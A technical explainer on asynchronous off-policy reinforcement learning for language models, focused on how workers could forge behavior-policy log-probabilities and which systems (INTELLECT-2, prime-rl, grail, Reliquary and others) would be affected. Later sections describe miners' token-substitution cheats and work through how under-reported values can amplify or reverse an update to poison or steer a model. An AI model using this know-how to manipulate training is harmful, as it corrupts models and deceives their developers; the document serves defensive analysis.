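# Forged behavior-policy log-probabilities in asynchronous off-policy reinforcement learning

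## What is a behavior-policy log-probability, and why would a trainer need it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task, grading the attempts, and updating the model to make the better ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mostly to improve mathematics, programming and tool use. Many now run it asynchronously, with one group of machines writing the attempts while another updates the model, and neither waiting for the other. The text used in an update therefore comes from a slightly older copy of the model. A standard correction for this needs the probability with which the older copy produced each token (a word or word fragment). The natural logarithm of that probability is the behavior-policy log-probability. A forged log-probability is one that was deliberately falsified on the machine that generated the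 text.

### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a *policy*. Training starts from a prompt, such as a competition math problem. A *worker*, a machine that generates text, samples tokens from the policy one at a time until it has a complete answer, called a *rollout*. A grader then assigns the rollout a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

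The raw reward is a poor measure of an attempt, because almost any attempt at an easy problem earns a 1. The *trainer*, the group of trusted machines that computes the updates, instead subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the *advantage*. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, the baseline is the average reward over several rollouts for the same prompt. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the advantages before any rescaling are 0.75 for the first and −0.25 for the others. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a sensible step in a failed answer is penalized too. The trainer changes the model's weights to make the first answer more probable and the other three less so, publishes the new weights as a *checkpoint*, and the workers start again.

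The policy gradient gives the direction of that change. Write $p_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$, $y$ for a rollout, $A(y)$ for its advantage and $J$ for the expected reward. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) goes through the derivation line by line. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible texts, of each text's probability times its reward. Differentiating that sum gives terms containing $\nabla p$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the result is again an average over texts, which sampling can estimate. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change this average, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so $\nabla\log p_\theta$ averages to zero over texts from $p_\theta$. Both the sampling estimate and the baseline subtraction need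 the texts to come from $p_\theta$ itself.

### Why the text is out of date

In the simplest schedule, the workers generate a batch with the newest checkpoint, then stop while the trainer updates. This wastes hardware because the whole batch waits for its longest response, and a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens for one prompt and far fewer for the next. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the workers generate without pause and the trainer updates whenever enough rollouts have come in. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 250 updates on mathematics took 14.8 hours, against 41.0 hours for a synchronous version of the same software. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, was nearly the same, at 42.2% for the asynchronous version and 42.0% for the synchronous one.

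Asynchronous training is faster but introduces *staleness*, the number of updates between the checkpoint that generated a rollout and the one in training. Some staleness comes from how weights are distributed. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes pipelines that broadcast new weights only once every several trainer steps. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that arises during generation from the lag that arises while a rollout waits for the trainer. In AReaL, a worker that receives new weights in the middle of an answer uses them to continue it, so one answer can contain tokens from several versions of the model. Fu and colleagues prove that such an answer is equivalent to a sample from a single policy that uses, for each token, the version that generated it. They also cap staleness, at eight updates for mathematics and four for programming in their main runs, and hold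 back new generation requests that would exceed the cap.

The workers need not belong to the organization that trains the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on text from a worldwide pool of machines that anyone could join. Each worker downloaded a checkpoint from a relay server, checked a central counter to see which training step still lacked rollouts, and submitted text for that step. Trusted *validators* checked the submissions before the trainer used them. The trainer computed its own log-probabilities from the policy at the start of each optimization step, rather than relying on the workers' probabilities.

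### Reweighting old text

Stale text breaks the condition behind the policy gradient. The formula asks for an average over texts from the current policy $p$, and the batch contains texts from an older policy $q$. Importance sampling is the textbook repair. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(y)]=\sum_y p(y)f(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

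The middle step only multiplies and divides by $q(y)$, so the identity is exact, provided $q$ gives some probability to every text that $p$ can produce. The fraction $p/q$ is the *importance ratio*. With $f = A\,\nabla\log p$, the right-hand side becomes the new model's policy gradient, estimated from the old model's text.

For example, suppose every text is a single token, A, B or C, and C is the right answer, with reward 1. The older policy chose C with probability 0.1, and training has since raised that to 0.4.

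| Token | Reward | Old policy $q$ | Current policy $p$ | Ratio $p/q$ | Advantage | Gradient without ratio | Gradient with ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | +0.9 | +0.09 | +0.24 |

About 100 of 1,000 samples from $q$ are C, so the raw average reward is 0.1, which is correct only for the old policy. Counting each C four times raises the average to 0.4, the correct value for the new policy. The advantages in the table use the raw 0.1 as their baseline because that is the average a trainer would compute from the data.

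The last two columns are the gradients with respect to the model's internal score for each token, from which a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) makes the probabilities. In such a model, the gradient of $\log p$ for a sampled token is 1 minus its probability on that token's own score and minus the probability of each other token on theirs. The entry for C with the ratio is then a sum over what the workers sampled, frequency times ratio times advantage times gradient:

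$$0.6\cdot0.5\cdot(-0.1)(-0.4)+0.3\cdot1\cdot(-0.1)(-0.4)+0.1\cdot4\cdot0.9\cdot0.6=0.24.$$

A and B are equally wrong and equally likely under the current policy, so the update should lower them equally, and with the ratio it does. Without the ratio, A falls twice as fast as B only because the old policy generated A twice as often, and C rises by 0.09 instead of the correct 0.24. The uncorrected column is exactly the gradient that was correct for the old policy.

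Software computes this ratio from logarithms. When the worker samples C, it records $\ln 0.1=-2.303$, which is the behavior-policy log-probability. The trainer computes $\ln 0.4=-0.916$. The difference is 1.386, and its exponential is the ratio, 4.

The correction is right on average but noisy in any one batch. About 35% of the time, ten samples from $q$ contain no C, and the estimated reward is zero. If they contain two Cs, the estimate is 0.8. This noise grows as $p$ and $q$ become more different, and much of what practitioners do to the ratio afterwards is a response to it.

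### Three policies where PPO has two

Importance ratios were part of the standard algorithms before anyone trained language models asynchronously. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the parent of GRPO, takes several gradient steps on one batch, commonly one to four according to Lambert, and after the first step the model is no longer the one that wrote the batch. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio. For a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to a prompt $x$, it maximizes

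$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big),\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it, and $A_i$ is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The clip stops the gradient once the ratio passes a bound in the direction the advantage favors. Inside the bounds, the gradient of each term is $\rho_{i,t}A_i\nabla\log p_\theta$, the importance-weighted policy gradient for one token. The original objective also penalizes moving away from a fixed reference model, but many reasoning runs leave this penalty out.

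The formula has two policies, $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{old}}$. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, noticed that the second does two unrelated jobs. As the denominator of an importance ratio, it must be the policy that sampled the data, or the gradient estimate is biased. As the anchor that limits how far one update can go, it can be any recent policy, and only its age matters. They gave the two jobs to two policies:

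- The *behavior policy* $q$ is the distribution from which the worker actually drew the tokens.
- The *proximal policy* $p_{\text{prox}}$ is a recent model on the trainer's side that anchors the update.
- The *current policy* $p_\theta$ is the model that the update is changing.

The decoupled objective clips the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{prox}}$ and multiplies the clipped term by a separate weight, $p_{\text{prox}}/q$. When the ratio is within the clipping bounds, the two fractions multiply to $p_\theta/q$, which is the original importance correction.

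Hilton and colleagues tested whether the separation matters by training agents on 16 video-game environments and holding each batch of data in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before using it. When they used the recent policy in place of the behavior policy in the ratio, training became highly unstable after even a short delay. When they used the behavior policy for both the ratio and the anchor, the ratio was correct but the stale anchor hindered learning. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old, which is more than 500,000 steps of play. These agents were not language models, but the first result shows that a denominator from the wrong policy can destabilize training even when nobody has forged it.

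Fu and colleagues applied the decoupled objective to language models, using the weights just before each training step as the proximal policy. In their 1.5-billion-parameter tests with a staleness cap of four, the standard objective scored 23.3% on AIME 2024 and the decoupled one scored 42.2%. The size of that gap is not a reliable estimate of the benefit, since the standard objective scored higher, 35.7%, with a cap of eight, but the decoupled objective was ahead at every cap they tried. Staleness still hurt the decoupled objective, which scored only 36.9% with no cap.

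*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes how much the ratio contributes. It derives the group-average update without assuming anything about which policy wrote the text, and concludes that clipping matters much more to GRPO than importance sampling does. It also shows, in a three-choice example like the one above, that the plain update can settle on an inferior policy if the training data are unsuitable and nothing restrains the step. So a trainer may be able to do without the denominator if it relies on other restraints.

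### One ratio per token

The identity above applies to whole texts, while GRPO uses one ratio per token. A model writes token by token, so the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the exact ratio for a text is the product of its token ratios:

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t .$$

The product of token ratios over a long text can become very large or very small. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), documentation for an open-source training library, uses a token ratio of 1.1 as an example. The product is about 2.6 after ten tokens and about 13,780 after a hundred. With a ratio of 0.9, it is less than 0.00003 after a hundred tokens. The average of the product over texts from $q$ is exactly 1, so a few enormous weights have to balance many tiny ones, and a batch of ordinary size may contain none of the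 enormous ones. If the trainer discards texts whose product is too large, it discards long answers first, even when each of their tokens has drifted no more than those of short answers.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, work out what the token version approximates. They write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If every $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t ,$$

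and the gradient of the right-hand side is the gradient of the sum of the separate token ratios. Token ratios are thus a first-order approximation to the exact correction, which drops every product of two or more deviations. For two tokens with ratios of 1.1 this is harmless (1.20 in place of 1.21). For a hundred such tokens the approximation gives 11 and the true product is 13,780.

The token ratio does not correct for context. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ratio corrects the choice of token at each stored history, but the histories still come from the behavior policy. Suppose the three-token model now writes texts of two tokens. The current policy would begin 40% of them with C, but only 10% of the texts in the data begin that way. At the second position, the token ratio corrects the probability of the second token but not the shortage of texts that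 begin with C, so everything the model could learn about continuing after C gets a quarter of its proper weight. The error at the first position is different. The rewards reflect how the old policy finished the text, and the new policy might finish it differently.

Hu and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest share of probability that $p$ and $q$ place differently at position $t$, let $A_{\max}$ be the largest possible advantage under the behavior policy, and let $L_q(p)$ be the objective whose gradient the token ratios give. Then

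$$|J(p)-L_q(p)|\le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2 .$$

The error limit grows with the square of the per-token shift. Across a thousand tokens, a shift of 0.0001 at each position limits the error to 2% of $A_{\max}$. A shift of 0.001 raises the limit a hundredfold, to twice $A_{\max}$, which guarantees nothing when rewards are 0 and 1. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller. Still, even exact, honestly reported log-probabilities leave a bias in token-level training, and that bias grows with length and staleness.

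### The numerator and the denominator

The trainer can always compute the numerator, $p_\theta$, because it has the current weights and the submitted tokens. One forward pass over the text gives $p_\theta$ at every position, and a pass with the weights saved before the update gives $p_{\text{prox}}$.

The denominator is a fact about something that happened earlier on another machine. It depends first on the weights the worker had loaded, or, after a switch in mid-answer, on which weights wrote which token. A trainer that keeps old checkpoints could load the right one, and would still be short of the exact value, because generation software and training software do not compute quite the same probabilities. Zheng and colleagues make this visible by splitting the ratio:

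$$\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}\times\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is now the worker's checkpoint as the training software evaluates it. The second factor is staleness. The first is the training-inference mismatch, which stays even at zero staleness. It comes from different numerical precision and different low-level routines, and the generating software can give slightly different outputs for the same input even on its own. For this reason Hu and colleagues store the probability that actually generated each token along with the rollout, and warn that computing an "old" probability later need not recover it.

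Sampling settings change the denominator much more than rounding does. Many systems divide the model's scores by a temperature before the softmax, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's old policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If a worker used that setting, the correct ratio for a sampled C would be 18.4 instead of 4, even though the checkpoint and the submitted token are the same. A trainer that has the setting can apply it in its own calculation, but it needs the worker's record to get the exact number, rounding included.

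## Which training systems use the log-probabilities that workers report?

Several asynchronous systems use the worker's log-probability directly in the loss. In most of them, the organization that trains the model also runs the workers, so nobody has a reason to send a false one. Projects that accept text from strangers have been more cautious. INTELLECT-2 never used its workers' log-probabilities, and Reliquary, a network that pays the operators of outside machines for training text, doesn't collect any. Another paid network, grail, collects and checks them, but it is unclear from its public documents whether it uses them in the loss.

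### INTELLECT-2 used its own numbers

INTELLECT-2 trained on stale rollouts from machines that anyone could enroll, but its trainer computed its own log-probabilities for the loss. Jaghouar and colleagues cite numerical instability rather than security as the reason: the log-probabilities from vLLM, the open-source engine that generated the text, were not numerically stable.

In INTELLECT-2, workers uploaded their rollouts as files, and a worker whose file failed validation was penalized and removed from the pool. The files included rewards and advantages that the worker had computed, and for coding problems the worker also ran the programs that the model wrote. Validators checked that the reported rewards and advantages lay within preset bounds, but a false reward inside those bounds would have passed that check. INTELLECT-2 was therefore probably exposed to false rewards, although a false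 log-probability could not have affected it.

Each round of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts for eight optimizer steps, with text generated by weights at least two rounds old. The ratio's denominator came from the trainer's own recent policy, so the ratio measured how far the model had moved while the trainer worked through one batch and did not correct for the staleness of the text. In the three-policy scheme, INTELLECT-2 had a proximal policy but no behavior policy. Jaghouar and colleagues had some evidence that omitting the correction was acceptable. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on text up to four steps old gave about the same reward curve as synchronous training.

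They modeled the arrangement on verl, the open-source library that Li's documentation covers. That documentation describes two data paths:

- In *decoupled mode*, the trainer runs the whole batch through its own model before the first update and uses the results as the proximal policy. The worker's log-probabilities enter the loss only if the user turns on the extra weight $p_{\text{prox}}/q$.
- In *bypass mode*, the trainer skips that pass and puts the worker's log-probability where the recomputed one would have gone, so the clipped ratio becomes $p_\theta/q$.

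Bypass mode skips a forward pass over each batch and makes the worker's report the only source of the importance ratio's denominator. Whether a false report is harmless or decisive can therefore depend on the library's settings.

### INTELLECT-3 and prime-rl use the engine's numbers

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, made the opposite choice for its next model. The loss in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's advantage by $p_\theta/q$, where $q$ comes from the engine that generated the token, and drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. The engine was still vLLM, but Senghaas and colleagues found that the mismatch between training and inference can crash a run several days in if it isn't addressed. The ratio $p_\theta/q$ reflects that mismatch, which a ratio between two models on the trainer's side can't do because it doesn't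 include the engine's probability.

The company could rely on the log-probabilities that the inference engine reported because it ran the engine itself. It trained the 106-billion-parameter model on a 512-GPU cluster that it had deployed. Reinforcement learning used 60 eight-GPU machines, 16 for training and 44 for generation. A coordinating process collected rollouts from the generation servers, batched them and passed them to the trainer. As in AReaL, the servers loaded new weights in the middle of an answer, and the probabilities they recorded already reflected each switch. The coordinator discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the policy.

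This is now the normal data path in prime-rl, the company's open-source training framework. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, a page of the framework's documentation, specifies that rollouts from the model in training carry their sampling log-probabilities for use in importance ratios. At the default settings, the loss for one token is

$$-\mathbb{1}\big(|p_\theta-q|\le 0.1\big)\,A\,\frac{p_\theta}{q}+0.001\,\log^2\frac{p_\theta}{q},$$

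where $p_\theta$ and $q$ are the two probabilities of the sampled token, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reported probability appears three times. It decides whether the token counts toward the reward term at all, it sets the token's weight there, and it enters a penalty on the distance between the two policies. The penalty has no advantage in it and applies even when the indicator is 0, so a false $q$ changes the gradient even for a token with zero advantage.

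Users can write their own loss function for prime-rl. The framework passes that function log-probabilities from the current policy and from the rollout-time policy, but has no separate field for old-policy log-probabilities recomputed by the trainer. If an operator attached outside machines to this setup, the log-probabilities those machines reported would enter the loss unless the operator added a step to replace them.

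Tinker, a hosted training service, has a similar interface. The loss described in Thinking Machines' *importance sampling* takes the sampled tokens, their advantages and the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded, which give the denominator of the importance ratio. The user supplies these arrays but is training their own model, so they have little reason to falsify them.

### The same path over the public internet

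*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes a run that used this design with workers on consumer hardware outside the data center. In 2026, the company Pluralis trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model on one data-center GPU, using text generated by 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto. The Macs never connected to each other or to the trainer. They read new weights from a shared storage bucket and wrote finished rollouts back to it, and a Mac could join mid-run by downloading the latest weights.

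Each Mac logged the probability of every token as it generated it, and the trainer divided by that value. The trainer also used it to drop tokens whose probabilities on the two machines differed by more than 0.2, if the update would have widened the gap. Miahi treats this gap as an engineering problem and describes no check on whether a logged value is true. That is reasonable for a small fleet that included the author's own laptop, but Miahi expects that thousands of Macs could join such a run. If strangers owned those Macs, the trainer would be dividing by unverified numbers that they supplied.

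### grail collects them, but may not train on them

grail does deal with strangers. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for computing work. According to Templar Research's *grail-v0*, the workers, which the project calls miners, generate rollouts. Validators check a sample of them, and a single central trainer updates the model. All three exchange files through cloud storage, in windows of about six minutes.

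A false rollout can change the model before validators reject it. Miners generate text in window 10 using the checkpoint from window 9, and the trainer learns from that text in window 11 while validators are still checking it. Templar Research accepts this risk, arguing that validators penalize the miner in the next window, that the trainer draws on miners with good records, and that one bad window did not destabilize learning in its experiments. It gives no figures for those experiments.

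A later change makes the one-window limit less certain. *Async Trainer Infrastructure* (erfanMhi, 2025) added a replay buffer, from which the trainer can sample a rollout again after its first use. The limit then holds only if something removes rejected rollouts from the buffer. The project's front page, *grail* (one-covenant), describes training on validated rollouts, so the order of training and validation may also have changed.

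Grail's miners generate text with one copy of the model and compute its log-probabilities with another. Grail's *Miner Setup* requires at least two GPUs, one for the generation engine and one for the second copy, which runs in different software. The second copy takes the finished text and computes the log-probabilities, along with a proof that the miner used the right checkpoint. It has to use the same attention routine as the validators' copy, or the proofs diverge. An honest miner therefore reports the log-probabilities that the validators' software would compute for the text with that checkpoint, and these differ slightly from the behavior-policy values.

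The trainer uses one ratio per rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\exp\!\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

The project's public descriptions don't establish where $\log p_{\text{old}}$ comes from. Grail lists the token log-probabilities in each upload as training data, next to the reward and the advantage, which suggests that the loss may use them. But one-covenant says miners track them to construct proofs, which could mean they have no role in the loss. If the loss does use them, the validators' comparison is the only protection the project describes specifically for these values, and under the original schedule it happens too late for the first update.

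### Two attacks that came close

None of these projects reports catching a miner or worker with forged log-probabilities, but this is weak evidence that nobody would try. Operators mostly owned the machines in the systems where reported log-probabilities certainly set the importance weights. In the systems where strangers ran the workers, the reported values either had no effect on those weights or had an uncertain one.

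grail did catch miners cheating in two other ways early in its deployment, and Templar Research describes both as attacks on the tokens. In the first, a miner generated the text with a smaller, cheaper model, then ran the correct model over the finished text to produce a valid proof. In the second, a miner altered the first few tokens of an answer to slip in a shortcut or the solution itself. The rest of the answer then came out short, since the model no longer had to work the problem out.

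Both attacks can also make the reported log-probabilities wrong for training, because validators require them to match the checkpoint's. Suppose the small model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the checkpoint gives it 0.05. To pass, the miner has to report the logarithm of 0.05, but the correct denominator in the importance ratio is 0.5 because the small model generated the token. A token that the miner inserted by hand is an even clearer case, because the miner produced it with a probability of about 1, regardless of the probability the checkpoint gives it. Templar Research doesn't say what these miners reported. If they reported the values needed to pass, their log-probabilities accurately described the checkpoint but not how the text was produced.

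### Reliquary reads only tokens

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes another Bittensor network, in which workers send only tokens, without log-probabilities or rewards. The trainer uses the current policy in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and publishes a checkpoint after every update, so the ratio is always exactly 1. To handle the difference between worker and trainer, it fixes in advance the random numbers that both use to choose tokens. In an 11-day run, 161 worker accounts supplied the text for 158 updates to a 9-billion-parameter model.

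Fanucci and El Hassani don't ask workers for log-probabilities, for two reasons. Workers on their network choose their own hardware, numerical precision and checkpoint, so the coordinator can't reproduce a reported probability to check it. The probability also determines how much a worker's own tokens count in the update, so paid workers would be setting their own influence. The first reason is weaker on a network like grail, which fixes the checkpoint and the software used to compute the reported values. But grail can check those values only because workers report the checkpoint's probability for each token instead of the probability with which the token was sampled.

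### What a worker controls, and why it might lie

A worker's owner fully controls one machine and can load different weights, lower the precision, change the temperature, edit the text, attach any numbers to it, or submit nothing. An operator also can't assume that the worker is running the official software. Templar Research encourages miners to rewrite it for speed. The standard version produces about 128 rollouts per window on one GPU, but the top miner was sending more than 7,000.

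The trainer computes the numerator of the importance ratio from its own weights, so workers can't forge it. Workers usually can't choose their prompts either. In INTELLECT-2, a worker's address, the step number and the worker's count of earlier submissions determined which problems it had to attempt, and validators repeated the calculation. Control over rewards differs more between systems. INTELLECT-2's workers reported them, grail's validators recompute them for the rollouts they sample, and Reliquary's workers don't set them.

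Money is the motive with the most evidence. These networks pay for output, and the worker's owner pays to compute it. grail raises each miner's share of the rollouts to the fourth power, so a miner that doubles its output multiplies its score relative to every other miner's by 16. The rule is meant to stop miners from splitting into many identities, since two halves would together receive an eighth of the original score, but it also increases the reward for any shortcut that saves time. On Reliquary's network, Fanucci and El Hassani calculate that a worker with a consumer graphics card could be paid for 59% more tokens per second by compressing the model to 4-bit weights, if the network paid for matching tokens without a minimum standard. An owner motivated by money doesn't care what the model learns and benefits from false log-probabilities only if they pass inspection. On grail, that means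 reporting the checkpoint's own log-probabilities.

A saboteur, perhaps a competitor of the model's owner, would report log-probabilities chosen to make the update damage the model. Someone who wants to steer the model would choose log-probabilities that give extra weight to rollouts with content they prefer. Templar Research lists training-data poisoning among the things its validators must prevent, but both attacks it saw in deployment look like attempts to save work. Sabotage and steering through log-probabilities remain hypothetical.

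### Honest numbers also disagree

A mismatch between a worker's reported log-probability and the trainer's recomputed value doesn't prove that the worker forged it. Miahi measured how much the two values can differ without forgery. Workers generated eight answers to each of 400 questions, and the trainer scored the same tokens with the same version of the model. One set of workers was the Macs, which stored the weights in 8-bit form. The other was an ordinary inference engine that shared the trainer's GPU and used the same 16-bit precision. Each comparison covered about 3.2 million tokens.

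| Share of tokens where | Macs, 8-bit | Shared GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2 | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of 2 | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| the two probabilities differ by more than 0.2 | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The median ratio was about 1 in both cases, and the large ratios came mostly from rare tokens. If a Mac gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 15, although the probabilities differ by only 0.0014. During the training run, where staleness added to the gap, the largest weight was 18.5, so a single ratio of 15 doesn't prove fraud.

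In these cases the Mac reports the correct probability for the 8-bit model that sampled the token, and the trainer's different number is correct for the trainer's own model. A forged value differs from the probability with which the worker sampled the token, which the trainer can't observe directly. A dishonest worker can also choose which tokens to misreport, such as only those in successful rollouts, whereas rounding error doesn't depend on the reward.

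A worker can also report a wrong log-probability by accident. In August 2025, LeonEricsson (2025), in *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*, was adding this kind of correction to TRL, an open-source training library. vLLM sometimes returned "not a number" instead of the chosen token's log-probability. Released versions of vLLM also couldn't return log-probabilities computed after all the sampling settings had been applied, so a worker using a temperature other than 1 could unknowingly send the wrong denominator for the importance ratio. This error has the same effect on the trainer's calculation as a deliberate one of the same size.

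| System | Who ran the workers | Source of the denominator | Could a false report enter the ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone who joined | Trainer, from its weights at the start of the step | No |
| verl, decoupled mode | Depends on the user | Trainer | Only with the extra weight turned on |
| verl, bypass mode | Depends on the user | Worker | Yes |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect, on its own cluster | Generating engine | Yes, but no outsider supplied one |
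| prime-rl, current default | Depends on the user | Generating engine | Yes |
| Pluralis run on Macs | 14 Macs in four countries | The Mac that generated the token | Yes, with no check described |
| grail | Paid miners | Not stated in its public descriptions | Only if the loss uses the miners' values |
| Reliquary | Paid workers | Trainer's current policy, so the ratio is 1 | No |

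## How does a false log-probability change the update?

A false log-probability multiplies its token's weight by a positive factor. The token counts for more than it should if the reported value is too low, and for less if it is too high. These effects follow algebraically from the update formula, but nobody appears to have published an experiment with deliberately forged values. The closest measurements come from experiments where the weights were uneven, either by design or for some other reason.

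The derivations assume that nothing limits the ratio, and some current methods come close to this. FlashREINFORCE (Hu and colleagues) does not clip its token ratios, although it drops whole rollouts whose probabilities have drifted too far. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) also records the probability of each sampled token and omits PPO's clip.

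### One token and six possible reports

Let $q$ be the probability with which the worker drew a token, $\hat q$ the probability it reports, and $f$ the error in the logarithm. Then

$$\log\hat q=\log q+f,\qquad \hat\rho=\frac{p_\theta}{\hat q}=\rho\,e^{-f}.$$

The trainer computes a ratio $\hat\rho$ equal to the true ratio times $e^{-f}$. It treats the reported log-probability as a constant when it differentiates, so the token's gradient is also multiplied by $e^{-f}$.

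Suppose the worker drew a token with probability 0.2 and the current policy also gives it 0.2, so the true ratio is 1. For a softmax, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is $\hat\rho A(1-p_\theta)$, shown in the last two columns below.

| Reported probability | Reported log-probability | Error $f$ | Computed ratio | Gradient, $A=+1$ | Gradient, $A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | −1.609 | 0 | 1 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
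| 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.693 | 2 | +1.60 | −1.60 |
| 0.06 | −2.813 | −1.204 | 3.33 | +2.67 | −2.67 |
| 0.01 | −4.605 | −2.996 | 20 | +16.00 | −16.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | +0.916 | 0.4 | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +1.609 | 0.2 | +0.16 | −0.16 |

A reported probability of 0.01 instead of the true 0.20 multiplies the token's weight in the update by twenty. Suppose the vocabulary has only one other token and the trainer takes a step of size 0.1 on this sample alone. With an advantage of +1, the token's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.23 under the honest report and to 0.86 under the forged one. With an advantage of −1, it falls to 0.18 and 0.01 respectively. A real batch has many more tokens, which dilute the effect of any single one, and the usual clipping rules would change several rows of the table.

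The bottom row shows the limit of over-reporting. A probability can't exceed 1, so $\hat q\le 1$ and the computed ratio $\hat\rho$ can't fall below $p_\theta$, the current policy's probability of the token. Over-reporting therefore leaves a token with at least a fraction $q$ of its true weight. A token that the worker drew with probability 0.95 keeps at least 95% of its weight, so over-reporting can greatly reduce the weight only of tokens that the worker was fairly unlikely to draw.

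Under-reporting has no comparable limit. A reported log-probability of −20 would give the token in the table a ratio of about 97 million. Accurately reported log-probabilities can also produce very large ratios. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) points out that ratios have no upper bound, so a few tokens that were very unlikely under the behavior policy can dominate the gradient.

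The limit on over-reporting also depends on the trainer rejecting log-probabilities above zero. Without that check, the trainer would subtract a reported value of +5 as usual, even though no probability has that logarithm, and the ratio in the table would shrink to about 0.001.

The trainer can't read $f$ off the ratio. An honest ratio already mixes staleness with training-inference mismatch. In the logarithmic form that *Stale but Stable* uses, a false report adds a third term:

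$$\log\hat\rho=\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}-f,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ again stands for the worker's checkpoint in the training software. The trainer sees only the total.

### Each token keeps its sign

Because $e^{-f}$ is positive for any real $f$, a false report has the same effect as multiplying the advantage by a positive number:

$$\hat\rho\,A\,\nabla\log p_\theta=\rho\,\big(e^{-f}A\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta .$$

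Unlike a false reward, a false log-probability can't reverse the direction of the update from a single rollout. The update still pushes a token's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if its advantage is negative.

That protection is weaker than it sounds, because the update is a sum over many tokens. Take a group of four attempts with advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and suppose the successful attempt and one failed attempt open with the same token. With true ratios of 1, the two pushes on that token add up to +0.5. If the worker reports a quarter of the true probability in the failed attempt, they add up to 0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25, and the model becomes less likely to begin the way the successful answer did. (The worker would then have reported two different probabilities for the same token after the same prompt, which looks suspicious.)

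A worker can also reverse the outcome of an update without changing the sign of any sampled token's weighted advantage. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that lowering one token's score in a softmax raises every other token's score in proportion to its probability. Suppose the worker and the current policy both give A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, only C is correct, and the baseline is 0.05. If the worker reports these probabilities truthfully, the update raises C. If it instead reports 0.0005 for B, the penalty on B is multiplied by 100, and most of what B loses goes to A. A's score then has a gradient of +0.178 and C's only +0.060, so a small step makes the correct answer less probable and the most common wrong answer more probable.

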